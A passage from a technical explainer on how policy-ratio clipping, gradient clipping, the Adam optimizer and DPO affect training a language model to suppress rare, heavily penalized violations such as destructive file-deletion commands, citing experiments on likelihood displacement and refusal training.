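Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) clips a single ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of its token ratios, so all the tokens reach the limit together. At ε = 0.2, a 20-token answer can still fall to about 1 per cent of its old probability, but the fall no longer has to be spread evenly across the tokens. One token, such as the path in a destructive command, could fall to about 1 per cent of its old probability while the other 19 stay the same. In a longer answer, it could fall even further. However, if the common tokens fall first, clipping can also stop the update from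 pushing down the path's probability.

**Clipped weights.** Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization (CISPO) clips the ratio and uses it only as a weight on the gradient. In Lambert's account, the push on a token is

clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) · A · ∇ log π

which never becomes zero because of the clip. A violation that has already fallen a long way still gets at least 1 − ε_low times its advantage. A related method, Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), limits the weight to between 0 and 1 for negative rewards, so the push fades as the violation becomes less probable.

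Qi and colleagues' Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) measures how much the distribution over tokens has changed. In its simplest form, once the sampled token's probability has changed by more than δ, it blocks updates that would push that probability further from its old value. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) contrasts this absolute limit with PPO's relative one. A token with probability 0.01 can't fall by more than 0.01, so a δ of 0.01 or more doesn't limit how far it can be suppressed.

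DPPO allows a smaller drop per update for probable tokens. If δ were 0.1, a token at 0.99 could fall to 0.89 in one update, while PPO would let it fall to 0.79. Over many updates, DPPO can suppress the token further than PPO because its limit doesn't shrink with the token's probability. Ten updates at the limit would bring the token to 0.11 under PPO and nearly to zero under DPPO.

The next table shows the push on a one-token violation as a multiple of its advantage. The policy sampled the violation with a probability of 1 in 100, and ε is 0.2 for all methods except DAPO, which has the higher upper limit. DPPO doesn't block any of these changes because its δ is at least 0.03.

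| Method | Probability halved | Unchanged | Probability quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, DAPO and GSPO | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Dual-clip PPO, c = 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| CISPO | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| TOPR | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| DPPO | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |

A softer alternative is to penalize changes in the ratio instead of cutting off the gradient. If the trainer subtracts λ · (ρ − 1)² from ρ · A, the best ratio for a sample considered by itself is 1 + A/(2λ), or zero if this is negative. A larger advantage then changes the ratio more, so the update reflects more of the safety penalty's size. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization* penalizes the variance of the ratio for a similar purpose. Schulman and colleagues tried the older approach of penalizing the KL divergence from the previous policy, but their best version scored 0.74, compared with 0.82 for clipping.

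### Why a looser lower limit is risky

Qi and colleagues tested what happens without the limit on negative samples. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it was known to be able to solve, so stable training should eventually get it to solve all of them. CISPO and a version without any limit both collapsed, while DPPO remained stable and came close to a perfect score.

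Qi and colleagues then added the weakest restriction that would prevent the collapse, which was to block updates on negative samples whenever the sampled token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose. At most 0.5 per cent of updates exceeded the 0.5 threshold, yet these caused the collapse. They suggest that heavily penalizing a token to which the model assigns high probability can damage the model's knowledge.

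For a large penalty, this result distinguishes common violations from rare ones. If the model almost always chooses a forbidden token, forcing that token's probability down in one update could damage the model. A violation with a probability of 0.01 can't fall by 0.5, so the restriction would never affect it.

A separate experiment supports looser limits for rare tokens. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and found that it learned considerably faster when they removed the ratio limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1. Removing both the upper and lower limits worked best. Removing only the lower limit made learning much faster at first, but performance later dropped as the model's outputs lost variety. Removing only the upper limit helped little.

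These experiments covered all improbable tokens in mathematical answers. Lifting the lower limit only for detected violations would affect far fewer tokens, so it might not reduce variety, but the experiments didn't test this.

On larger mathematics runs, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with asymmetric clipping limits and had better final results in five model configurations. The comparison methods were often unstable, and CISPO collapsed in one run. DPPO also reached higher rewards than GRPO in two RLHF experiments with a learned reward model, and one of the models it trained had a length-controlled win rate of 80.9 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0. These results favor DPPO as a general training method, but they don't measure how quickly it suppresses a rare violation with a large penalty.

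None of these variants makes violations easier to sample, so a developer might save violations and train on them again. Suppose the policy gave a violation a probability of 1 in 100 when it was sampled and now gives it 1 in 10,000. The ratio of new to old probability is 0.01, so PPO's clipping removes the violation's gradient. TOPR and DPPO scale its advantage to 1 per cent. CISPO scales it to 80 per cent, but CISPO was among the methods that collapsed. To keep training on old violations at full strength, the developer needs a loss that doesn't depend on this ratio.

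## What gradient clipping and the Adam optimizer do to a large penalty

Gradient clipping and the Adam optimizer limit how far one batch can move the model's weights, however large its advantages are. This limit applies even if the penalty hasn't been shrunk earlier, which can happen. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, computes advantages without dividing by the standard deviation, and PPO's ratio clipping normally doesn't act on the first step of a batch.

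### One cap for the whole batch

The trainer combines the updates from all samples in a batch into one long vector, the *gradient* g, with one entry per weight. *Gradient-norm clipping* shortens this vector if its length, or norm, exceeds a cap c. The trainer replaces g with

g · min(1, c / ‖g‖)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 1.0 as the typical cap on the gradient norm. Suppose the ordinary answers in a batch produce a gradient of norm 1, and a single violation raises the norm to 300. The trainer then divides the whole vector by 300. The direction stays the same, so the violation still dominates the batch, but the gradient now has the same norm as in a batch without a violation. The ordinary answers contribute only 1/300 of what they would have without the violation. With a penalty ten times as large, the norm would be about 3,000 before clipping and still 1 afterward.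 The only real change would be that the ordinary answers' contribution fell to about 1/3,000.

According to the guide, clipping matters more in reinforcement learning than in imitation training because gradient norms vary more between batches. The guide says that without clipping, one batch with a gradient 100 times the normal size can destroy the model in a single step. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent* (2025) reports a milder effect in a language-model agent trained with PPO. Without gradient clipping, the agent collapsed soon after its best performance. Clipping delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

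According to the guide, clipping on more than 20 per cent of steps suggests that the learning rate is too high or the batch too small. Many training runs exceed that figure. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), which trained models to imitate other models, the gradient norm exceeded the cap of 1.0 on most steps. In *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), a study of very small bilingual models, the norm exceeded the cap on 98.7 to 99.99 per cent of steps after warmup, and was typically 2.6 to 3.6. Clipping therefore divided an ordinary gradient by about 3. It would have divided a gradient of norm 300 by 300, so a gradient about 100 times the usual size would have ended up the same size as the others.

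Neither of those studies used reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning trainers use similar caps. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) and *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) both set the cap at 1.0, while *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) set it at 0.001. A lower cap clips the gradients of more batches, so the original sizes of those gradients matter less.

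### Batches that all count the same

Suppose that each batch in the running example has four safe and four risky answers, and that the trainer only centers the rewards. Under plain gradient descent, a batch without a violation raises the logit for risky answers by 0.125 times the learning rate, while a batch with one violation lowers it by 62.4 times the learning rate, about 500 times as much. About one batch in 25 contains a violation, so the downward pushes outweigh the upward ones overall by about 20 to 1.

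Clipping can reverse this because it caps each batch's gradient norm. About 24 batches push the model toward risky answers for every batch that pushes it away, so training discourages risky answers only if the cap is at least 24 times the norm of an ordinary batch. If the cap is ten times that norm, a batch with a violation can offset at most ten ordinary batches, and training encourages risky answers. If every batch reaches the cap, a batch with a violation offsets only one other batch.

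When all batches count the same, training discourages risky answers only if more than half of the batches contain a violation, which requires at least 69 risky answers per batch. If batches have 1,024 answers and half are risky, nearly every batch contains a violation, so training makes risky answers rarer. This progress would stop once risky answers fell to about 7 per cent of the batch.

Real batches also contain other prompts, which makes the prohibition easier to learn. A violation dominates its batch's gradient, so the push against the risky choice gets almost all the length that clipping permits. In an ordinary batch, the push toward the risky choice shares that length with everything else the model is learning. If that push makes up a tenth of the ordinary gradient, a violation in one batch out of eleven is enough to balance the upward pushes from the other ten.

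### How Adam sets the size of a step

The optimizer decides how far each weight moves. Most trainers use Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*, or AdamW, a version that shrinks the weights slightly in a separate operation. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square:

m = β1 · (old m) + (1 − β1) · g

v = β2 · (old v) + (1 − β2) · g²

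change in the weight = learning rate · m / (√v + ε)

The constants β1 and β2 set how quickly older gradients lose weight in the averages, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero, which matters mainly early in training. If the trainer clips gradients, g is the clipped gradient in both averages, as the equations in *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) show.

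Multiplying every reward by 1000 multiplies m by 1000 and v by a million. The step stays the same because √v also grows by a factor of 1000. *Unit Scaling* (2023) states that this holds exactly only if the factor is the same at every training step and ε is zero. Loss terms that the trainer doesn't multiply, such as a separate KL penalty, become weaker relative to the rewards. A fixed clipping cap also changes the step, because larger rewards make more batches reach the cap.

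A developer can use this cancellation to avoid clipping by multiplying the whole loss, including the KL term, by 1/1000. A gradient of norm 300 then has norm 0.3, which is below a cap of 1, and Adam restores the steps to their usual size if ε is small enough. This has the same effect as raising the cap to 1000, so it also removes the cap's protection.

### The step after one huge gradient

A safety penalty isn't a constant factor, because it enlarges the gradient only in batches that contain a violation. Suppose that a weight's gradient has been zero for a long time and then takes the value G once. The averages become

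m = (1 − β1) · G and v = (1 − β2) · G²

so the size of the step is

learning rate · (1 − β1) / √(1 − β2)

The size of a sudden gradient, G, cancels out of Adam's update. With β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, the values that Kingma and Ba recommend, the weight moves by about 3.2 times the learning rate. With β2 = 0.95, it moves by only 0.45 times the learning rate. A steady gradient of any size moves the weight by one learning rate at every step, so with β2 = 0.95 a sudden penalty of −1000 moves it less than half as far as a small steady gradient does in one step.

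Gradients are rarely zero before a large penalty. The next table assumes earlier gradients had a typical size of 1 and averaged zero. It gives the first step after a larger gradient, as a multiple of the learning rate.

| Size of the new gradient | Step with β2 = 0.999 | Step with β2 = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 3.02 | 0.45 |
| 1000 | 3.16 | 0.45 |

Adam preserves most of a signal's size up to about ten times the usual gradient when β2 = 0.999, but loses much of the difference by that point when β2 = 0.95. Published reinforcement learning settings include both values. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) uses 0.999 with a learning rate of 5 × 10^−6, so an isolated violation can change each weight by at most about 1.6 × 10^−5 in its first step. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* and *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report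 on a large reasoning model, all use 0.95.

An isolated gradient keeps moving the weights after the first step, because the average m falls by only 10 per cent per step. The steps add up to about 32 times the learning rate with β2 = 0.999, and to about 5.8 times with β2 = 0.95. This total is large compared with ordinary steps in reinforcement learning, where gradients partly cancel each other. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared each new gradient with the accumulated average. Their directions were almost identical in imitation training, with a cosine similarity of 0.997, and unrelated in reinforcement learning, at −0.007. When gradients are unrelated, the typical Adam step is only about 0.23 times the learning rate.

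These bounds also qualify the guide's warning about a single catastrophic batch. With Adam, a gradient 100 times the normal size doesn't produce a step 100 times as long, but it can still move many weights unusually far at once, and it affects later steps.

### Slower learning afterward

A large gradient affects v long after it has stopped affecting m. Because Adam divides by √v, this slows ordinary learning, as a large divisor does in PopArt. If ordinary gradients have size 1 and a violation produces a gradient of 1000, √v rises to about 32 with β2 = 0.999 and to about 224 with β2 = 0.95.

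With β2 = 0.999, the divisor takes about 1,390 steps to halve, and the violation takes about 6,900 steps to contribute no more to v than ordinary gradients do. With β2 = 0.95, the figures are 27 and about 210 steps. A weight with a steady ordinary gradient loses the equivalent of about 5,600 steps of learning to one violation when β2 = 0.999, and about 180 when β2 = 0.95. Most of Mukherjee and colleagues' runs with GRPO lasted 270 steps. In a run of that length with β2 = 0.999, an early violation of this size would slow ordinary learning until the end.

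Gradient clipping mostly prevents this. If the cap is twice the size of the ordinary gradient, a violation hardly changes v, so ordinary learning continues, but the update no longer reflects the size of the penalty.

### When Adam reverses the preference

As with a running reward scale, the slowdown helps the prohibition in the running example. Suppose there is no gradient clipping and a violation occurs regularly every 25 batches. With β2 = 0.999, the divisor hardly changes between violations, so the downward pushes still outweigh the upward ones by about 20 to 1. With β2 = 0.95, the divisor shrinks noticeably between violations, but the ratio is still about 19 to 1.

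But the reversal can return here too if violations become rare. With β2 = 0.95, training starts to push the model toward risky answers when violations are about 190 batches apart, which for batches of eight answers means about 7 per cent of answers are risky. With β2 = 0.999, the gap can grow to about 9,000 batches, and the share of risky answers can fall to roughly 0.14 per cent, before this happens. Irregular gaps make the reversal come sooner, because long gaps have a disproportionate effect toward risk. Gradients from other prompts that use the same weights delay it by keeping the divisor from shrinking as far.

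Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019) proved in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* that Adam can fail in this way, and gave a very similar example. The optimizer adjusts a number x between −1 and 1 to minimize a loss whose slope is 1010 with probability 0.01 and −10 otherwise. The average slope is +0.2, so the best value of x is −1. With β2 = 0.99, Adam moved to +1, the worst possible value. In this example, the rare slope contributes only 2 per cent more to the average than the common slope takes away, so a small distortion is enough to reverse the direction. The penalty in the running example has a much larger margin.

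The theorem by Reddi and colleagues holds for any fixed β1 and β2 with β1 less than √β2, which covers all the settings above. *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022) argues that ordinary Adam can converge when β2 is large. The two results are compatible because Reddi and colleagues choose the problem after fixing β2. A developer starts with a given problem and can raise β2 to suit the expected time between violations.

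Reddi and colleagues' remedy, AMSGrad, uses the largest v so far in its divisor instead of the current v, so the divisor cannot shrink between violations. AMSGrad found the right answer in their example. But with a penalty of 1000, a single violation can make ordinary steps permanently smaller by a factor of 32, or of 224 with β2 = 0.95, unless the developer raises the learning rate to compensate.

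### Settings that preserve more of the size

A larger ε also preserves differences in gradient size. When ε is much larger than √v, the divisor is almost constant, so a gradient 1000 times as large produces a step about 1000 times as long. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) found that in a model with 20 million parameters and ε = 10^−6, √v was no larger than ε for about 40 to 71 per cent of the entries in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors.

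But these weights barely learn from ordinary batches. In *MiniMax-M1*'s training, gradients ranged from 10^−18 to 10^−5, and most were below 10^−14. With ε = 10^−8, a gradient of 10^−14 moves a weight by about a millionth of the learning rate. According to the report, the common training library VeRL uses this ε with β2 = 0.999 by default, which can keep training from converging. *MiniMax-M1* therefore lowered ε to 10^−15, as did *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). The smaller ε makes ordinary learning possible again, but it also restores Adam's limit on a large penalty's effect for most weights.

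Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) has no such limit, since it moves each weight by the learning rate times the gradient. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SGD matched AdamW in reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding, though researchers had long considered it unsuitable for training large language models. They tested Qwen3 and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On Qwen3-8B, the average mathematics score was 55.8 per cent with SGD and 55.6 per cent with AdamW. SGD usually needed a learning rate of 0.1, compared with 10^−6 for AdamW.

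The experiments didn't test a rare, large penalty. SGD worked at a learning rate of 1 but crashed at 10, which is 100 times the usual value. At the usual rate, a violation with a gradient 1000 times the ordinary size would produce a step 1000 times as long as an ordinary one, ten times the increase at which SGD crashed. One such step may do less damage than a whole run at too high a rate, but a developer would probably want to clip the gradient, and clipping would remove the extra size that SGD had preserved.

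It is safer to ensure that each batch contains both violations and ordinary answers. Clipping divides every sample's contribution by the same number, and so does Adam for any given weight. The penalty therefore keeps its relative size within a batch, although the relative size of the signals from different batches is not preserved. With 1,024 answers per batch, half of them risky, a typical batch contains about five violations. In almost every batch, the gradient then discourages the risk if the penalty is 1000 but encourages it if the penalty is 10.

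A developer without enough memory for large batches can sum the gradients of many small batches before clipping and running the optimizer. The developer can also spread the prompts that provoke violations evenly over the batches. Both methods work only while the policy still produces enough violations for each batch to include some.

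## Vanishing gradients and falling likelihoods in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on a fixed set of pairs, so a developer can include violations in every batch even after the policy has stopped producing them. But the loss has no term for a penalty of −1000, and training can make both the preferred and the rejected output less likely. In one experiment, the drop in the likelihood of preferred outputs made models refuse fewer harmful requests than before training.

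### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual RLHF objective with a KL penalty of strength β. The policy that maximizes it is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Z(x) is a sum over all possible outputs, which is far too large to compute. Solving for the reward gives

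r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

Any policy is therefore the best policy for some reward function, which Rafailov and colleagues call its implicit reward. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. For a preferred output w and a rejected output l, the margin is

d = β · log(π(w) / π_ref(w)) − β · log(π(l) / π_ref(l))

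and the DPO loss is −log σ(d). Each training step moves the weights in the direction

β · σ(−d) · (∇ log π(w) − ∇ log π(l))

The factor σ(−d) is the gradient weight from reward modeling, and it shrinks in the same way as the margin grows. How soon it shrinks depends on β. If training has divided the odds of the rejected output relative to the preferred one by F, the weight is

1 / (1 + F^β)

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the gradient for each preference pair is scaled by a weight of 1/(1 + F^β), where F is the factor by which training has increased the likelihood of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. The weight starts at 0.5. With β = 1, it falls to 0.001 when F reaches 1,000. With β = 0.1, a common setting, it is still 0.33 when F is 1,000 and doesn't fall to 0.01 until F is about 10^20. So when β is small, saturation rarely stops a rejected output from becoming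 less likely.

As in reward modeling, the weight doesn't reflect severity. Removing it isn't a good alternative, since Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without it. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) notes that some preferences are stronger than others and requires a larger margin for those, for instance when the rejected response is harmful. But a larger margin can't raise a pair's weight above 1.

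When violations can't be recognized from the text, DPO is also subject to the reversal that comparisons cause in the running example. Risky answers then win 99 of 100 comparisons, so the best policy under DPO multiplies the odds of a risky answer by 99^(1/β), or about 9 × 10^19 at β = 0.1.

### Does DPO forbid in the limit?

DPO seems to suppress recognizable violations more strongly than any finite penalty. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that if annotators always prefer one answer to another, the rejected answer has zero probability at the minimum of the DPO loss. This is true for every value of β, which sets the strength of the pull toward the reference model. They tested this on a toy problem with three possible answers and one comparison for each pair. At every β they tried, the DPO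 policy ended up always giving the answer that had won both its comparisons.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues regard this as a defect, because unanimity in a small sample is weak evidence. If 80 per cent of people prefer an answer, three annotators will all choose it about half the time. With one label per pair, every pair is unanimous. They argue that RLHF suffers less because the reward model underfits such labels and its scores stay finite.

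At the optimum, every output that loses all its comparisons has a probability of zero. A developer might welcome this defect for outputs they want to prohibit, but if each answer appears in only one pair, it affects half of all the answers, including those that lost because of a typo. Actual training stops well short of the optimum, and how close an output's probability gets to zero doesn't reflect how much harm the output would do.

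The guarantee also covers only outputs in the data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example in which three answers are equally likely under the reference model, but the preference pairs compare only the first two. The loss determines only the ratio of those two probabilities, so infinitely many policies are optimal, including some that almost always give the third answer. Their example uses their own loss, IPO, but the same holds for DPO. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that real data almost always fail to determine a single optimal policy in this way. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) uses a different argument to conclude that DPO's optimum can give very high probabilities to tokens that never appear in a preferred output.

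This matters for a prohibition because a category such as "commands that destroy a user's files" includes far more commands than any dataset contains. In a real network, the probabilities of the missing commands don't change independently, because they depend on the same weights as the outputs in the data. Training on some destructive commands can make others less likely or more likely.

### When the preferred output falls too

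The loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. Suppose the preferred and rejected outputs each start at 10 per cent. The next table shows two possible results of training, with β = 0.1.

| | Preferred | Rejected | All other outputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.69 |
| First result | 50% | 0.5% | 49.5% | 0.49 |
| Second result | 1% | 0.01% | 98.99% | 0.49 |

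Both results have the same loss, but in the second the policy hardly ever gives the preferred answer. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the preferred answer's probability. They consider it benign if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Displacement is common in ordinary preference training. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and found that the implicit reward of preferred answers fell below zero while their margin over rejected answers kept growing. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) offers a partial, purely theoretical explanation, which is that the shape of the loss makes training lower the probability of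 rejected outputs faster than it raises the probability of preferred ones.

Razin and colleagues show that displacement can occur even with one-token answers and a single training example. They gave the model a statement and asked whether it agreed. They first trained each model to give the preferred token, then applied DPO to one prompt. The table gives the largest fall in that token's likelihood during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

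| Model | Preferred and rejected token | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "No" and "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "No", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
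| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "Sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability moved to other spellings of the preferred token, but when they were similar, much of it went to tokens with the opposite meaning. For example, training a model to say "No" rather than "Never" could make it say "Yes".

A model computes a vector for the text so far, called the *hidden embedding*, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of this vector with the token's own vector. Training on a pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the tokens are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what their vectors have in common, and the difference may point in a direction unrelated to the preferred token.

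Suppose one coordinate measures how firmly a word denies something, with 1 for "No", 1.5 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". "No" minus "Never" is −0.5, which points toward "Yes". The scores then change in proportion to −0.5 for "No", −0.75 for "Never" and +0.5 for "Yes". The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" rises relative to both. Training also adjusts the tokens' vectors, which raises the score of "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

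### A score for troublesome pairs

For answers of several tokens, Razin and colleagues' analysis leads to the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions in the preferred answer, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. Then

CHES = H_w · H_l − |H_w|²

The score is zero if the two sums are equal and strongly negative if they point in different directions. It can be positive if the rejected answer is longer, because hidden embeddings of different answers mostly point in similar directions. A higher score predicts more displacement.

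To test this, they ranked the pairs in two general preference datasets by CHES score and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, the order of the scores matched the order of displacement in every model. Training on pairs with high scores made the preferred answers much less likely, while training on pairs with low scores made them more likely. Two simpler measures of similarity failed to identify the pairs that caused displacement, including edit distance (the number of changes that turn one text into the other), which earlier work had linked to displacement.

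### Refusal training that reduced refusals

In the main experiment of *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more harmful requests. Both models already refused most of them. The researchers took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, and had each model write two answers to every prompt. They used a judge model to label each answer as a refusal or not, and marked refusals as preferred over other answers. If both answers had the same label, they used a reward model to choose the preferred one. They trained on 85 per cent of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

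DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drop was similar on the test prompts. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) repeats one of the cases, a request for steps a terrorist organization could take to infiltrate a government agency. Gemma refused it at first but could comply after DPO. Preserving helpfulness doesn't justify this result, because refusal was the only aim of the training.

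Refusal rates probably fell because of the composition of the data. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs resembled "No" and "Never". Pairs of the same type also tended to have higher CHES scores than mixed pairs. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two compliant answers, refusal rates fell as they had on the full dataset.

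They compared three remedies:

- **Filtering.** They kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. The refusal rate rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well, but with more pairs than that refusals fell again.
- **An added likelihood loss.** A term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer also prevented the drop, but it increased refusals less than filtering did.
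- **Different answers.** They replaced the models' own answers with SORRY-Bench's, which came from many models and carried human labels. The preferred answers became more likely, and the refusal rate didn't drop.

Filtering by CHES score takes little compute, since the scores can be computed in one pass through the dataset. A developer can get part of the benefit more simply by leaving out pairs in which both answers are acceptable or both are violations. However, a CHES filter would probably also discard pairs of deletion commands that differ only in the path, and the model needs those pairs to learn which deletions are violations.

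### Squeezing probability toward the likeliest output

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, attribute falling likelihoods to the downward push on rejected responses. When a gradient step of size η lowers one output's log-probability, that output's logit falls by η · (1 − its probability). Each other output's logit rises by η times its own probability, so the most likely of them gains the most.

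The next table shows this calculation for a coding assistant that usually deletes files. Training lowers the probability of one rare destructive command, with η = 1.

| Output | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another destructive command | 90% | +0.90 | 95.8% |
| A question to the user | 5% | +0.05 | 2.3% |
| A refusal | 4% | +0.04 | 1.8% |
| The rejected command | 1% | −0.99 | 0.16% |

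The rejected command becomes much rarer, but the two safe outputs also lose more than half their probability. The total probability of destructive commands rises from 91 to about 96 per cent. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. They prove that in simple models the most likely of the other outputs always gains probability. The effect on the remaining outputs is only a tendency, and it is stronger when the distribution is more concentrated and when the rejected output was already unlikely.

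DPO also pushes the preferred output up, which can cancel the squeeze. If both answers are single tokens and each token has an independent logit, the cancellation is exact, because DPO raises one logit, lowers the other and leaves the rest unchanged. In longer answers, the two pushes apply after different preceding words, so they no longer cancel. The shared hidden embedding instead explains Razin and colleagues' single-token results.

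Ren and Sutherland trained models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the likelihood of many kinds of answers. During DPO, the preferred answers, the rejected answers and rephrased versions of both all became less likely. To find out where the probability went, they recorded the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answer. The log-likelihood of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. They suggest that this may be why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

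When β is small, DPO's gradient weight shrinks too slowly to reduce squeezing much. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, similarly attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected outputs to which the model already assigns low probability. It finds that DPO's weight often isn't small enough to suppress their gradient. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to other methods that push outputs down, including GRPO.

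For a prohibition, squeezing is worst when the policy has almost stopped producing violations, which is also when developers most want to rely on offline pairs. Even then, squeezing makes the model safer if its most likely output is a safe answer.

Ren and Sutherland propose making the rejected answers more likely before DPO by first training the model to imitate both the preferred and the rejected answers. Before DPO, this model lost slightly more often than it won against one trained only on preferred answers. After two to six passes of DPO, ChatGPT picked this model's answers in 65 to 69 per cent of comparisons and Claude picked them in 52 to 60 per cent. But when the rejected answers break a prohibition, this method trains the model to write violations and relies on DPO to undo that training.

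Rejected outputs are also more likely under the model if it wrote them itself, so Ren and Sutherland's account supports collecting them from the current policy. This isn't enough to prevent a drop in refusals, because Razin and colleagues' models wrote both answers in each pair and still refused less after training.

### Later results on safety data

Recent safety experiments show more than one kind of failure. *Suan* (2026) compares several preference losses across a range of base models. DPO and SafeDPO, a variant that *BSO* (2026) describes as reordering pairs by safety labels, were among the best at avoiding harmful answers. But both refused more harmless requests and wrote worse answers. In *Suan*'s likelihood measurements on Gemma-2, both methods made the preferred answers much less likely.

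Displacement thus came with excessive refusal in this comparison but with fewer refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment. Both results are possible because the loss doesn't determine where the freed probability goes. That may depend on the model's existing tendencies and on how many pairs contrast a refusal with a harmful answer. *Suan* also reports that both safety and quality got worse under DPO at β = 0.01. At that setting the gradient weight is still 0.39 when F is 10^20, so saturation barely limits the updates.

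DPO can also leave behavior unchanged. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to stop earlier versions of a small Brazilian-Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. One attempt used β = 0.1 and paired good refusals with harmful answers the model had given. The training metrics were nearly perfect, but the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The third attempt used a newer version of the model and training data that included a dataset of about 28,400 pairs, but it didn't help either.

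The developers attribute this to a strong existing tendency to comply, combined with too little data. The loss allows for this, because if a refusal starts at a probability of one in a billion and becomes 100 times more likely, the margin improves but the model still almost never refuses. The test used only sixteen prompts, so a model with a true refusal rate of up to about 17 per cent could plausibly have refused none of them. Even that rate would be far below what the training metrics suggested.

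### Repairs and what they do to a prohibition

Several losses are designed to keep the preferred output's likelihood from falling. They differ in how far the rejected output's likelihood can fall under them, which matters at least as much for a prohibition.

| Loss | Preferred output | Rejected output |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | May fall | No lower limit |
| DPO-Positive | A fall counts extra | No lower limit |
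| DPO with a likelihood loss | Always pushed up | No lower limit |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | May fall | Odds relative to the preferred output divided by 148 |
| Cal-DPO, β = 0.1 | Target of 148 times its old probability | Target of 1/148 of its old probability |

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, proposed DPO-Positive, which penalizes any fall of the preferred output below its reference probability. It subtracts

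β · λ · max(0, log(π_ref(w) / π(w)))

from the margin. If the log-probability of the preferred output falls by a and that of the rejected one by b, the margin becomes β · (b − (1 + λ) · a). Both can still fall while the loss improves, but with λ = 50 the rejected output's log-probability has to fall more than 51 times as far. The term sits inside the sigmoid, so its protection weakens as the pair saturates. Pal and colleagues report that the method beat DPO on a wide variety of datasets and tasks, even where the two answers differed a lot, but these were mostly tests of general ability.

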